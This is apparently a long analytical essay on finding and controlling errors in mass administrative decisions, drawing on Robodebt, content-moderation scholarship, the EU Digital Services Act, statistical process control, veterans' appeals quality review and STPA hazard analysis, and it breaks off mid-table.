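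The success rate also depends on how many correctly refused people appeal. Suppose 18,000 of the benefits office's 20,000 refusals are correct, so 10% are wrong. If 1% of those 18,000 claimants appeal and lose, there are 380 appeals and 42% succeed. If 5% do, there are 1,100 appeals and only 15% succeed, even though the office is equally accurate in both cases.

Appeals can still be an efficient way to find errors, although they reach few of them. If each appeal takes an hour, the office in the first example spends 2.4 hours per correction, about as much as if it sent its riskiest decisions to a single reviewer.

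### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's scheme known as Robodebt used annual tax records to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. Most of the account below comes from the inquiry's overview, which a law blog reproduced as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

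Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared this total with what the person had declared. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the total evenly over the fortnights in the period. For any fortnight in which this average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefits, the system recorded an overpayment.

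A shop worker might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year without claiming benefits, then lose her job and spend the second half on benefits with no earnings. If her employer reports the whole year as her period of work, averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She then appears to owe money for those 13 fortnights, although everything she declared was true.

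Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged incomes, and when they did, the recipient had often agreed that the result was realistic. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and asking employers for pay details. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the department intended to handle most of them online with as little staff involvement as possible. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

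The department had evidence in 2014 that the method was inaccurate. In its own analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that nothing would change in how the government assessed income.

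Almost every step of an appeal was difficult. The department wrote to former recipients at the postal or online addresses it had on file, which many no longer used, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed their annual income because the figure was right, but nobody had warned them that the system would average it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. To contest a debt, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

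Some people still reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could review the decisions. In a parliamentary answer, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister, Shorten, describes a series of tribunal decisions from 2016 onwards that questioned the legal basis for averaging. Tribunal members cancelled debts on the ground that averaging alone was not evidence of what a person had actually earned. The same reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on averaging alone, including people who never appealed.

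The department applied each ruling only to the person who had won. It obtained any other evidence the tribunal asked for and recalculated that person's debt, but continued to average everyone else's income. Its arrangements with Social Services required it to refer rulings that raised a significant point of law or policy, so that the two could consider an appeal, but it generally didn't. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a government appeal to the tribunal's higher tier would have made the cases public. The lower tier did not publish its decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt had little chance of learning that others had won.

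The official in charge of the department's appeals branch admitted to the inquiry that she had not read one key ruling. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per person, although the staff had other work. Counting how often the tribunal gave "averaging" as its reason for cancelling a debt would have revealed the pattern without anyone having to read every decision.

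A system-level review can also fail badly when the reviewer depends on the organisation under review for information. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt as a system. The Department of Social Services supplied a new legal opinion in favour of income averaging and a false explanation of why its 2014 opinion no longer mattered. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality and reported that its business rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited that report against critics for years. Tribunal members had the simpler task of deciding whether the evidence in one file proved a debt, and some of them saw that averaging alone did not.

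Two people ended the scheme by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the government's own lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services then recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. An agency can protect a bad rule this way for as long as it is willing to give in to every determined opponent. The second case, *Amato*, ended in a settlement, but the court also declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. In November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on such data.

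The government later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme also did harm that no refund could undo, including reported suicides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's conclusion that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court.

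Many recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern how individual rulings affect general rules. The commission recommended that the payments agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions. It also called for a clear path to review wherever the government automates decisions. The Australian Government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle. These changes to the system's design are meant to give individual appeals more influence.

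### Decisions made before any case exists

Online platforms make far more decisions than a benefits agency, and legal scholars have argued about whether appeals can control them at all. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that the choices that matter most come before any individual case, and so describes giving users more rights to contest decisions as "accountability theatre". Douek contends that such rights seem the obvious way to hold a platform to account because people wrongly picture moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another and users appeal to a higher level.

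In an interview with Hendrix (2022) in *The Sunday Show*, Douek said that platforms decide what their software amplifies, which outside fact-checkers to trust, and when to share information with governments, and that they may also remove a network of accounts for working together to deceive people, even though each post is harmless. A reviewer who looks at only one of those posts can't tell whether the removal was right.

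Platforms also choose which mistakes to risk. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and inadvertently removed posts by volunteers who were sewing them. A looser filter would have left the volunteers' posts up but let through more sellers of counterfeits. An appeal can restore one volunteer's post, but the platform has to set the filter's strictness for all posts together. Ari Waldman, who reviewed Douek's article for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, similarly argues that restoring a post does not change the platform's training or organisation.

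Facebook created the Oversight Board to hear appeals. For every appeal from someone who wanted another person's post taken down, the board received 20 from people who had lost a post of their own. As Douek says in the interview, there is no reason to think that Facebook makes 20 times as many mistakes when it removes posts as when it leaves them up. People care more about their own posts. Wrongful awards at the benefits office go unappealed for a similar reason. If managers judged the software by how many appeals against its decisions succeeded, they could improve its record by approving almost everyone, and wrongful awards would multiply without producing complaints.

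In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick accepts that moderation is a system but objects to almost everything else in Douek's argument. She complains that Douek never properly defines "systems thinking" and that the court-like picture of moderation Douek attributes to earlier scholars is a caricature. Douek cites just eight works to support that picture, including Klonick's own, and Klonick says none of them describes moderation so crudely. She adds that scholars had been writing about moderation as a complex system for more than twenty years.

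Klonick also argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, so anyone who wants to understand the whole has to study them too. This seems to me stronger than the dispute about who said what, if it is read as a point about design. She worries that setting the two approaches against each other could undo protections that users have only recently won, and she is wary of Douek's proposal for a government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

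Robodebt partly supports both scholars. The averaging rule stayed in place after people won at the tribunal, as Douek would expect, but individual cases also exposed the fault and eventually ended the scheme. Douek acknowledges that a single error may be an early warning of a wider failure, so the two scholars disagree more about where regulators should direct their effort than about the value of complaints. Waldman sides with Douek but warns that systemic regulation can also become a performance, in which companies produce audits and compliance reports but change very little.

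### Both approaches in one law

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 combines individual complaints with duties that concern the whole system. Article 20 requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, and platforms may not decide complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

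Articles 34 and 35 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess at least once a year the serious risks from the design and use of their services, including risks to freedom of expression, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider how the companies recommend and moderate content, so it covers many of the choices Douek describes as upstream.

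Douek criticised the individual rights while the Act was still a draft. In the interview with Hendrix, Douek doubted that reviewing a Facebook post again six months later was worth much, and saw no evidence that longer procedures would make decisions more accurate. The first objection is fair when the post is a joke about yesterday's news, but weaker when someone has lost an account they use to run a business.

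The gap between the two sets of duties is a more serious problem. When a complaint is justified, Article 20 requires the platform to reverse the decision, but it doesn't require the platform to fix the cause of the mistake. Articles 34 and 35 could require this, but only of a very large service and only if the mistake contributes to a serious risk. A medium-sized platform could therefore comply with Article 20 by restoring each post while keeping the faulty rule, much as Human Services complied with the tribunal.

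### What an agency owes a person

An appeal can be valuable even to someone who loses it. Some Robodebt recipients had in fact been overpaid, and according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, they could not get clear information about how much they owed or why. Without an explanation, a person can't check even a correct debt or see how to avoid another. The inquiry also found that the scheme made many people feel like criminals. A hearing treats the person as someone whose account might be true, which respects their dignity regardless of how often hearings change the result.

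Complaints can also reveal errors that designers did not foresee, and *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) adds that the rule itself can be wrong. The paper compares preventing harmful speech in advance with punishing it afterwards, and argues that having to judge a violation gives people an occasion to ask whether they still support the rule. Its subject is punishment, but much the same seems true of appeals, since an official who has to defend a refusal to the person affected may find the rule hard to defend. The paper also accepts that the volume of online speech is a strong reason to invest in good rules beforehand.

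Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is mainly about software that applies fixed rules, for instance to benefit claims. American law protects people through hearings when an agency decides a case, and through public notice and comment when it makes a rule. Citron argues that automation blurs this distinction because a programmer who translates a statute into code can change its meaning, and so make policy without public comment. A hearing officer who sees only the output may not notice the change. She proposes audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each decision, and wants hearing officers to explain how much they relied on the computer. She also wants agencies to test their software and let the public comment on its rules.

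In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which deals mainly with machine learning, Aziz Huq asks whether people should have a right to a human decision-maker, an idea he finds in Article 22 of the EU's data protection law. He considers arguments from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, from individual treatment, and from the wider effects on society, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. This emphasis on the quality of the tool is close to Mashaw's idea of management as an aspect of due process.

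Robodebt supports Huq's doubts about human decision-makers. The shop worker would have been no better off if an official, rather than a computer, had divided her income by 26. A court that could enforce a standard for the method itself might also have stopped the averaging without waiting for more complaints.

But being right on average is not enough when the law entitles a person to a specific sum. Averaging gave the correct annual income for the shop worker but the wrong income for every fortnight. To show this, she needed to see the calculation and have someone accept her payslips as evidence. The kind of audit trail Citron proposes would have shown her that the calculation assigned her A$1,000 in fortnights when she had no job. Citron's approach therefore seems better suited to benefits and other legal entitlements, where facts about one person can settle the matter. Huq's is more persuasive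 for predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, because no document can prove the answer at the time of the decision and a hearing may add little to a good forecast.

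## Sampling decisions and controlling the process

An organisation can estimate how often its decisions are wrong by having staff thoroughly check a random sample and calculate the share that are wrong. This estimate, which overrides and appeals cannot provide, includes wrongful awards and wrongful refusals that people accepted.

Checking a sample corrects few errors directly. If the benefits office checked 400 decisions a month, or 4,800 a year, it would correct about 192 of its 4,000 errors. The purpose of sampling is to learn about the process that produces the other 3,808. An inspector who only throws out a faulty part leaves the worn tool that made it in use, so there will be just as many faulty parts tomorrow.

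### Common and special causes

Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, drew the first control chart in 1924 to help factories decide which changes in quality were worth investigating. He separated two kinds of cause, which Deming later called common and special. Common causes, such as a confusing claim form, are part of the process and act all the time. A special cause, such as a software update that misreads dates, is out of the ordinary. A process with only common causes is stable, meaning that its results vary within predictable limits.

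Staff can often find a special cause by asking what has changed. If only common causes are at work, nothing has changed, and when a manager demands to know why March was worse than February, staff will probably cite a coincidence. The only way to reduce errors from common causes is to change the process. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* reminds students that a stable process can still be a bad one. The benefits office's faulty rule, which causes 1,000 errors every year, is a common cause if it is older than the office's records.

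Deming used a funnel to show what happens when managers confuse the two. Someone drops marbles through the funnel at a target on a sheet of paper and may move the funnel between drops. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* lists the four rules from Deming's 1986 account. Under the first, the funnel stays over the target. Under the second, the person corrects for each miss, so if a marble lands 3 cm to the right, the funnel moves 3 cm to the left. Because the miss was due to chance, this correction leaves the funnel 3 cm off target for the next drop.

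The harm is easy to calculate. Let eₖ be the chance error of drop k, measured from the point below the funnel. After each correction the funnel stands at −eₖ from the target, so the next marble lands at:

eₖ₊₁ − eₖ

Each result now contains two independent chance errors instead of one, so the variance doubles and the typical spread grows by about 41% (a factor of √2). A simulation in *Variation and Funnel Experiment*, an article by the software vendor SPC for Excel, gives an increase of about 40%.

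The other two rules are worse. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* reports that the results "explode" if someone measures each correction from the target instead of from the funnel's last position, and wander further and further from the target if someone puts the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

The Deming Institute compares this with managers who change policy after the latest staff survey or reset a quota to match current output. At the benefits office, a manager might demand more evidence from claimants after every wrongful award and less after every wrongful refusal. Each change would respond to a real mistake, but claimants with borderline cases would get different decisions depending on whose case came before theirs.

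The experiment doesn't justify leaving every process alone. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that adjustment can increase variation but says this doesn't often happen in continuous process industries, where engineers have used active control with excellent results for decades. The marbles' errors are independent, whereas a tank that is too hot this minute will probably be too hot the next. If successive errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance under Deming's second rule is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance with a fixed funnel, so correcting every miss reduces the variance when ρ is above one half. Some of the benefits office's errors may drift in this way. If rents rise every month and the software uses last year's figures, adjusting promptly is better than waiting.

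Deming also defined tampering narrowly, as "action on the system without action on the fundamental cause of the trouble". An official who traces one wrongful refusal to a faulty rule and repairs the rule has acted on the cause. One Robodebt file was enough to show that averaging could not establish what someone had earned in a fortnight. The funnel experiment therefore does not rule out learning from a single complaint, provided that someone works out what went wrong before changing anything.

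### A control chart for the benefits office

To draw a control chart for an error rate, the office needs its usual rate, p, and the number of decisions in each sample, n. The limits are:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate. With 400 decisions sampled a month and p at 4%, the standard error is just under one percentage point, and the limits are about 1.1% and 6.9%. The office expects 16 errors in a sample and investigates if it finds 28 or more, or 4 or fewer. A month with 22 errors is within the limits and needs no special explanation.

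If the true error rate doubles to 8%, the chart has about an 80% chance of signaling in the first month and about a 96% chance of signaling within two months. The checks take 800 hours a year, roughly half of one reviewer's time, compared with 16,700 hours for checking every decision. But the chart doesn't prevent the additional wrong decisions, about 330 a month, that the office makes while the problem lasts.

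The chart is much slower to reveal smaller changes:

| True error rate | Additional errors a year | Chance of a signal in any month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 5% | 20 months |
| 6% | 2,000 | 23% | 4 months |
| 8% | 4,000 | 80% | 1 month |

If the office set its limits at two standard errors instead of three, it would be more likely to notice a rise to 5%, with about a one-in-five chance each month. But it would also get a false alarm roughly every year and a half, compared with less than one in 20 years. After each false alarm, staff would look for a special cause that doesn't exist, and they may change something that was working. A larger sample avoids this trade-off but takes more hours.

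All these figures assume that the people who check the sample are right. If they were no better than the reviewers in the approval example, with a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%, they would report an error rate of 4.88% in a normal month. If the true rate doubled, the reported rate would rise only to 6.76%. Even with limits redrawn around 4.88%, the chance of a signal in the first month would fall from four in five to about one in seven.

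The people who check samples therefore need better evidence and more time than ordinary reviewers. Sampling makes this feasible. If two people independently spent 10 minutes on each of the 4,800 sampled decisions, they would need 1,600 hours in total, less than a tenth of the time it would take to review every decision once.

The chart would never signal the old faulty rule, because its 1,000 errors are already part of the usual 4%. But about 48 of the 192 errors in a year's samples would come from that rule. If staff record the cause of each error they find, the rule will appear as the cause of about a quarter of them.

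### Rare harms and small groups

Suppose the office finds no serious harm, such as an eviction after a wrongful refusal, in a sample of 400 decisions. If the true rate of serious harm is h, the chance of finding none is (1 − h)⁴⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when h is about 0.75%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the office can't rule out 750 serious harms a year among 100,000 decisions. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the sample size. To show that there are fewer than about 10 serious harms a year, the office would need about 30,000 checks that found none. That effort might be better spent looking for ways to make such harm impossible.

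An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. This happened to claimants in Northern Ireland in HMRC's Child Benefit search, but they accounted for only about 3.5% of the closed enquiries. A random sample of 400 enquiries would contain about 14 from Northern Ireland, too few to measure the error rate there with any precision.

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples each one separately. HMRC could draw 100 enquiries from Northern Ireland and 300 from elsewhere. It could then get the overall rate by multiplying each group's rate by that group's share of all enquiries (3.5% and 96.5%) and adding the results. This would make the Northern Ireland figure far more precise and the overall figure slightly less precise.

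But someone has to identify the group first. ACUS warns that stratified samples can systematically miss some kinds of problems, that targeted selection helps with known problems but may miss others, and that purely random samples waste time on cases unlikely to contain errors. It recommends combining methods. In a 2021 report for ACUS, the legal scholars Daniel Ho and David Marcus and the former Social Security official Gerald Ray add that staff may take more care with the kinds of cases they expect to be sampled and less with the rest.

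### The management side of due process

Mashaw made the legal argument for sampling in 1974. Due process is the constitutional duty to treat people fairly before depriving them of something, and American courts had mostly understood it as a right to a hearing. Mashaw thought hearings alone could not keep a large benefits programme accurate. The cases that reach appeal are "mysteriously selective", a phrase quoted in Ho, Marcus and Ray's report. If fairness requires accurate decisions, an agency should therefore have to measure and manage its accuracy, whether or not anyone complains.

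The advantages he listed for sampling included lower cost and a better chance of separating random errors from systematic ones. He also argued that checking a sample can be better than checking everything, because an agency that corrects each error is under less pressure to fix the process. This is plausible but hard to accept from a claimant's point of view. If ten perfect reviewers were available, 4,000 people a year would be better off with them, and the office could still tally the causes of the errors they found.

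The Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weighs a person's interest in a benefit, the government's interest, and the risk that the procedure will wrongly take the benefit away. Ho, Marcus and Ray read this as a test of a whole system's accuracy, which would make quality assurance a constitutional requirement. This reading gives agencies a reason to care about people who never appeal, but it offers less to a person who receives a wrong decision from an agency that is accurate on average.

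Mashaw returned to the subject in *Comment from Senior Fellow Jerry L. Mashaw on Quality Assurance Systems* (2021), a short note on the 2021 report. He pointed out that state examiners, not judges, make most Social Security disability decisions. Nobody appeals the awards or most of the refusals, so quality assurance is "the only quality check available" for them. This is perhaps his strongest argument, and it applies equally to automated decisions.

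In its 1973 recommendation, ACUS said that reports on sampled decisions should identify the unit responsible for an error and separate mistakes in the decision itself from mistakes in gathering evidence or following procedure. It also wanted agencies to study how much a claimant's money, social status and access to help affect the result. In 2021, ACUS added that findings should reach the people who write the rules, and that agencies should periodically check whether quality assurance is achieving its aims.

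### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals followed much of this advice. It hears appeals from American veterans after the Department of Veterans Affairs denies their claims, mostly for disability benefits. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, some 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year, and a disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve.

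In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme in which a team of experienced staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions before the Board issued them. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court reversed or sent back.

Random selection also created a natural experiment, because any difference beyond chance between reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have come from the review. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, when attorneys reviewed 5–10% of drafts. If the review removed errors that mattered, veterans in the reviewed group should have appealed less often or won a smaller share of their appeals.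 The paper found no appreciable effect on either, and its estimates were precise, so a small sample can't explain the result.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The same reviews that should have corrected errors also produced the Board's accuracy figure, the share of sampled drafts in which the attorneys found no error. An attorney who found more errors made the Board look worse. For over a decade the Board told Congress and the public that its accuracy was between 91% and 95%, and SIEPR notes that performance figures affected its funding. (Other organisations also distort the measures by which outsiders judge them.)

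The attorneys applied a very lenient standard. When they found no errors in a draft and the veteran later appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. Ho, Marcus and Ray's report cites research showing that one agency's review standard weakened without any formal change. A control chart would not have revealed this, since it would have shown steady, high accuracy.

The reported accuracy also limited how many decisions the programme could change. If attorneys passed 91–95% of drafts, judges received memoranda about only 5–9% of them. Even if every memorandum had prevented an appeal, more than nine in ten veterans in the reviewed group would have received the same decision as before.

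The gap between the Board's accuracy figure and the court's results is weaker evidence against the Board than it looks, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal and the court often sends cases back for poor explanations, which don't mean the outcome was wrong. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed drafts is stronger evidence because it avoids both problems. According to the report for ACUS, the study also found that errors were about as common in decisions nobody appealed as in decisions overall. The Medicare Advantage statistics lack an error rate for unappealed decisions, though the one here relies on the judgement of the same lenient attorneys.

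David Ames, who co-wrote the study, had run the review office and had come to suspect that its work wasn't helping veterans. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. The article still supports quality assurance, but calls for outside intervention and oversight by the people affected alongside internal management.

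Outside auditors can find an agency's quality checks too strict or too lax. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, argued in *Veterans' Benefits* that the Board was understating its accuracy by counting formatting errors. In *VA Disability Benefits*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Curda (2023) describes a programme that drew sound samples but did little follow-up.

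In the 2022 fiscal year the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the Board's newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against the Board's goal of 92%. They counted only mistakes they considered "undebatable", and they notified the judge by memorandum only if most of the attorneys and the head of their office agreed. The judge could ignore the memorandum, and the Board didn't track whether anyone corrected the error. One official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked it, and the Board had lost the original data behind its figures for two of the four years GAO examined.

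Curda also found that the Board had not fully analysed why its most common errors happened. One type, decisions on issues outside the Board's jurisdiction, fell from about 20% of all errors to 4% in a year. Officials couldn't say what had caused the drop. In process control, a sudden improvement deserves as much investigation as a sudden decline, because it may show what works or that reviewers have stopped looking for the error.

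### A failed programme and an untested one

Critics of system-level design can fairly cite the Board's programme, which had random samples, expert reviewers and regular reports, much of what reformers had wanted since 1973, and did veterans no measurable good. But the experiment compared drafts that attorneys had reviewed with drafts that they hadn't. If the Board had used its findings to train every judge or clarify a rule, both groups would have improved and there would have been no difference to measure. The researchers tested whether correcting a random sample of cases improved those cases, so the result is partly a failure of case review.

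Curda's findings give little reason to think that the Board improved its work more generally. An agency under pressure may well adopt the part of quality assurance that produces a reassuring number and leave out the part that requires it to change. The Board's failure to carry out process control is a weak reason to call process control sound, because supporters could excuse any failed programme in the same way. A fair conclusion is that sampling by itself achieves very little, and that organisations can't be relied on to carry out the rest of process control.

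The Social Security Administration went further in looking for causes. According to the report for ACUS, the agency had learned by the early 2000s that its appeals body kept sending cases back to judges for much the same reasons, with little effect on how the judges decided. Staff mapped the issues in 2,000 types of decision and assigned codes to 156 specific errors. They could then see which errors clustered in one office or with one judge, and which occurred everywhere. Some persistent errors came from ambiguous policy, which the agency then clarified.

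This is much closer to what Deming had in mind, but the evidence that it worked is weaker. Ray helped run the appeals operation that he and his co-authors praise. The agency also built software called Insight, which checks draft decisions for about 30 possible problems, such as a finding that someone can do a job that their disability rules out. Errors and processing times fell after staff adopted Insight, but nobody evaluated it rigorously. The best study is therefore of a badly run programme rather than this more promising one.

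Social Security also had a failure in the early 1980s, when its "Bellmon Review" initially selected judges for review because they were especially likely to award benefits. Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the programme. A quality programme that looks for errors only in awards tends to make judges refuse more people, whatever its official purpose.

It is uncertain how far these lessons apply to automated decisions. A judge can ignore a memorandum, but software applies a corrected rule immediately and in every case. That removes one reason the Board's programme failed. The incentive to count errors leniently remains, and a mistaken correction takes effect just as quickly as a good one.

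### Hold-out cases

A sample can show how often software is wrong, but an agency considering replacing staff with software also needs to know how often the staff would have been wrong. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho have proposed that agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide without the software's help. These hold-out cases provide a benchmark that stays up to date as the law and the claimants change.

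Suppose the benefits office sets aside 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions a year. Staff decide each of these cases from the beginning, while the software records what it would have decided without showing anyone. If each case has only two possible outcomes, the office can find out whether staff or software is more accurate by examining only the disagreements. When the two agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases add equally to each side's errors. If they disagree in 90 cases and careful investigation finds the software right in 60, the software made 30 fewer errors than the staff.

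Because staff never see the software's answer, the comparison avoids the problem in the heart-sound trial, where physicians gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. In some fields, the comparison also supplies outcomes that would otherwise be missing. If a bank's staff approve some applicants whom its software would have rejected, the bank can learn whether those people repay their loans.

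The benchmark varies with the staff who decide the hold-out cases. Ho, Marcus and Ray's report mentions two judges in the same Social Security office, with the same kinds of claimant, who granted 89% and 19% of claims. Whether software looks generous or harsh could depend on which judge it is compared with, so the office needs to spread hold-out cases randomly among many staff. Some claimants will also wait longer than they would have with the software, which is a reason to hold out only as many cases as the comparison needs.

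Errors that staff and software share are harder to detect. If Robodebt's designers had held out cases for officials who also divided annual income by 26, the officials and the computer would have agreed, so a review of disagreements would not have revealed that the averaging was wrong. An office that uses hold-out cases should also check some of the agreed decisions against the law and against evidence that neither the staff nor the software used, such as payslips.

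## Analysing the decision system for hazards

Hazard analysis starts from a system's design. Analysts map how the system makes decisions and carries them out, then look for ways it could do harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Sampling, by contrast, finds errors that an organisation has already made, and is poor at finding rare ones.

### Harm without a broken part

Engineers traditionally study safety by dividing a machine into parts, estimating how often each part fails and combining the results. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that safety belongs to the whole system because it depends on how the parts interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which no part failed. In one case, car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them.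 The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferry's movement had triggered it.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 for a similar reason. Its software had to cut the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this from such sensors, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

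The same can happen at the benefits office. Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone who currently earns less than £1,200 a month. A warehouse worker loses his job on 3 June and starts to receive the benefit a week later. On 20 June the office's software looks up his latest wage record, finds £1,600 for May and stops his next payment. A reviewer confirms that £1,600 is more than £1,200. The worker has no income, even though the employer reported the right wage on time, the software applied the right limit, and the reviewer compared the two figures correctly.

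A presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, distinguishes unreliable systems from unsafe ones. Some systems are both, but a part can fail without causing harm, and reliable parts can interact in ways that do cause harm.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this distinction to the first International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI and mainly technical ways to reduce them. Dobbe argues that the experts equated a model's reliability with the safety of the system around it. An accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, weather forecasts for aviation can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

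Dobbe concludes that nobody can call a model safe without considering where people will use it, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The claim about context is convincing, but "oxymoron" is too strong, because the argument shows only that each use needs its own analysis, which some uses might pass. Reliability still matters at the benefits office, where more up-to-date wage records would prevent many wrongful suspensions.

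### Controllers and what they know

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, organisation or program) directs a process towards a goal through control actions, which are commands such as "suspend this payment". The controller uses feedback, which is information about the process, to update its process model, or picture of the current situation. It then chooses the next command based on that model.

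*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the Mars landing as one such loop. Vibration in the legs produced false feedback, the computer's process model changed to "on the ground", and the computer gave a command that would have been correct after touchdown. In the warehouse worker's case, the office's software is the controller, the suspension is the control action and the wage record is the feedback. The software's process model has him earning £1,600 a month, which was true in May.

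### One suspension in four steps

Leveson and Thomas teach a four-step method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts usually revise earlier steps as they learn more.

Analysts begin by naming the losses that the people concerned want to prevent. At a benefits office, for example, an entitled claimant might be unable to pay for food or rent, or public money might go to people who aren't entitled to it. Analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Wrongly suspending a claimant's benefits is a hazard even when that claimant has savings, because the next claimant may have none.

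In this example, the hazard is that the office stops a payment based on an outdated income record. Leveson and Thomas would prefer broader wording, such as "an entitled claimant receives no money", because naming one cause at this stage can hide others, but the narrow wording keeps the example short. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the office must not stop a payment on income grounds unless it knows the claimant's current income.

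The choice of losses shapes the whole analysis. If managers listed only payments to ineligible people, the warehouse worker's suspension would not count as a problem. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe, so people with different interests have to deliberate about it.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what directs each part of the system, with arrows running down the page for commands and up for feedback. In the benefits office example, legislators are at the top, followed by the managers who set rules and targets, then the reviewers, the software and the payment system. Each arrow means only that a channel exists, since people ignore instructions and messages get lost.

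Drawing the map can be enough to expose a fault. The worker gave the date he lost his job on his claim form. Suppose the software that checks incomes doesn't read claim forms, and the call centre staff he rings can't stop a suspension. The office then has the right information, but only where nobody can act on it.

In the third step, analysts list unsafe control actions. Few commands are unsafe in all circumstances, so each entry has to describe the context that makes the command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recognise four forms of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the software and to a reviewer who can put a suspension on hold so that payments continue while someone investigates.

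| Form | Software suspends a payment | Reviewer holds a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The claimant now earns too much, but the payment continues | The wage record is out of date, but the reviewer lets the suspension through |
| Given wrongly | The claimant now earns less than the limit | The claimant really does earn too much |
| Wrong time or order | The suspension starts before the claimant can answer a letter | The hold comes after the payment date |
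| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The suspension continues after the claimant proves his income | The hold ends before his payslip arrives, or lasts for months while overpayments build up |

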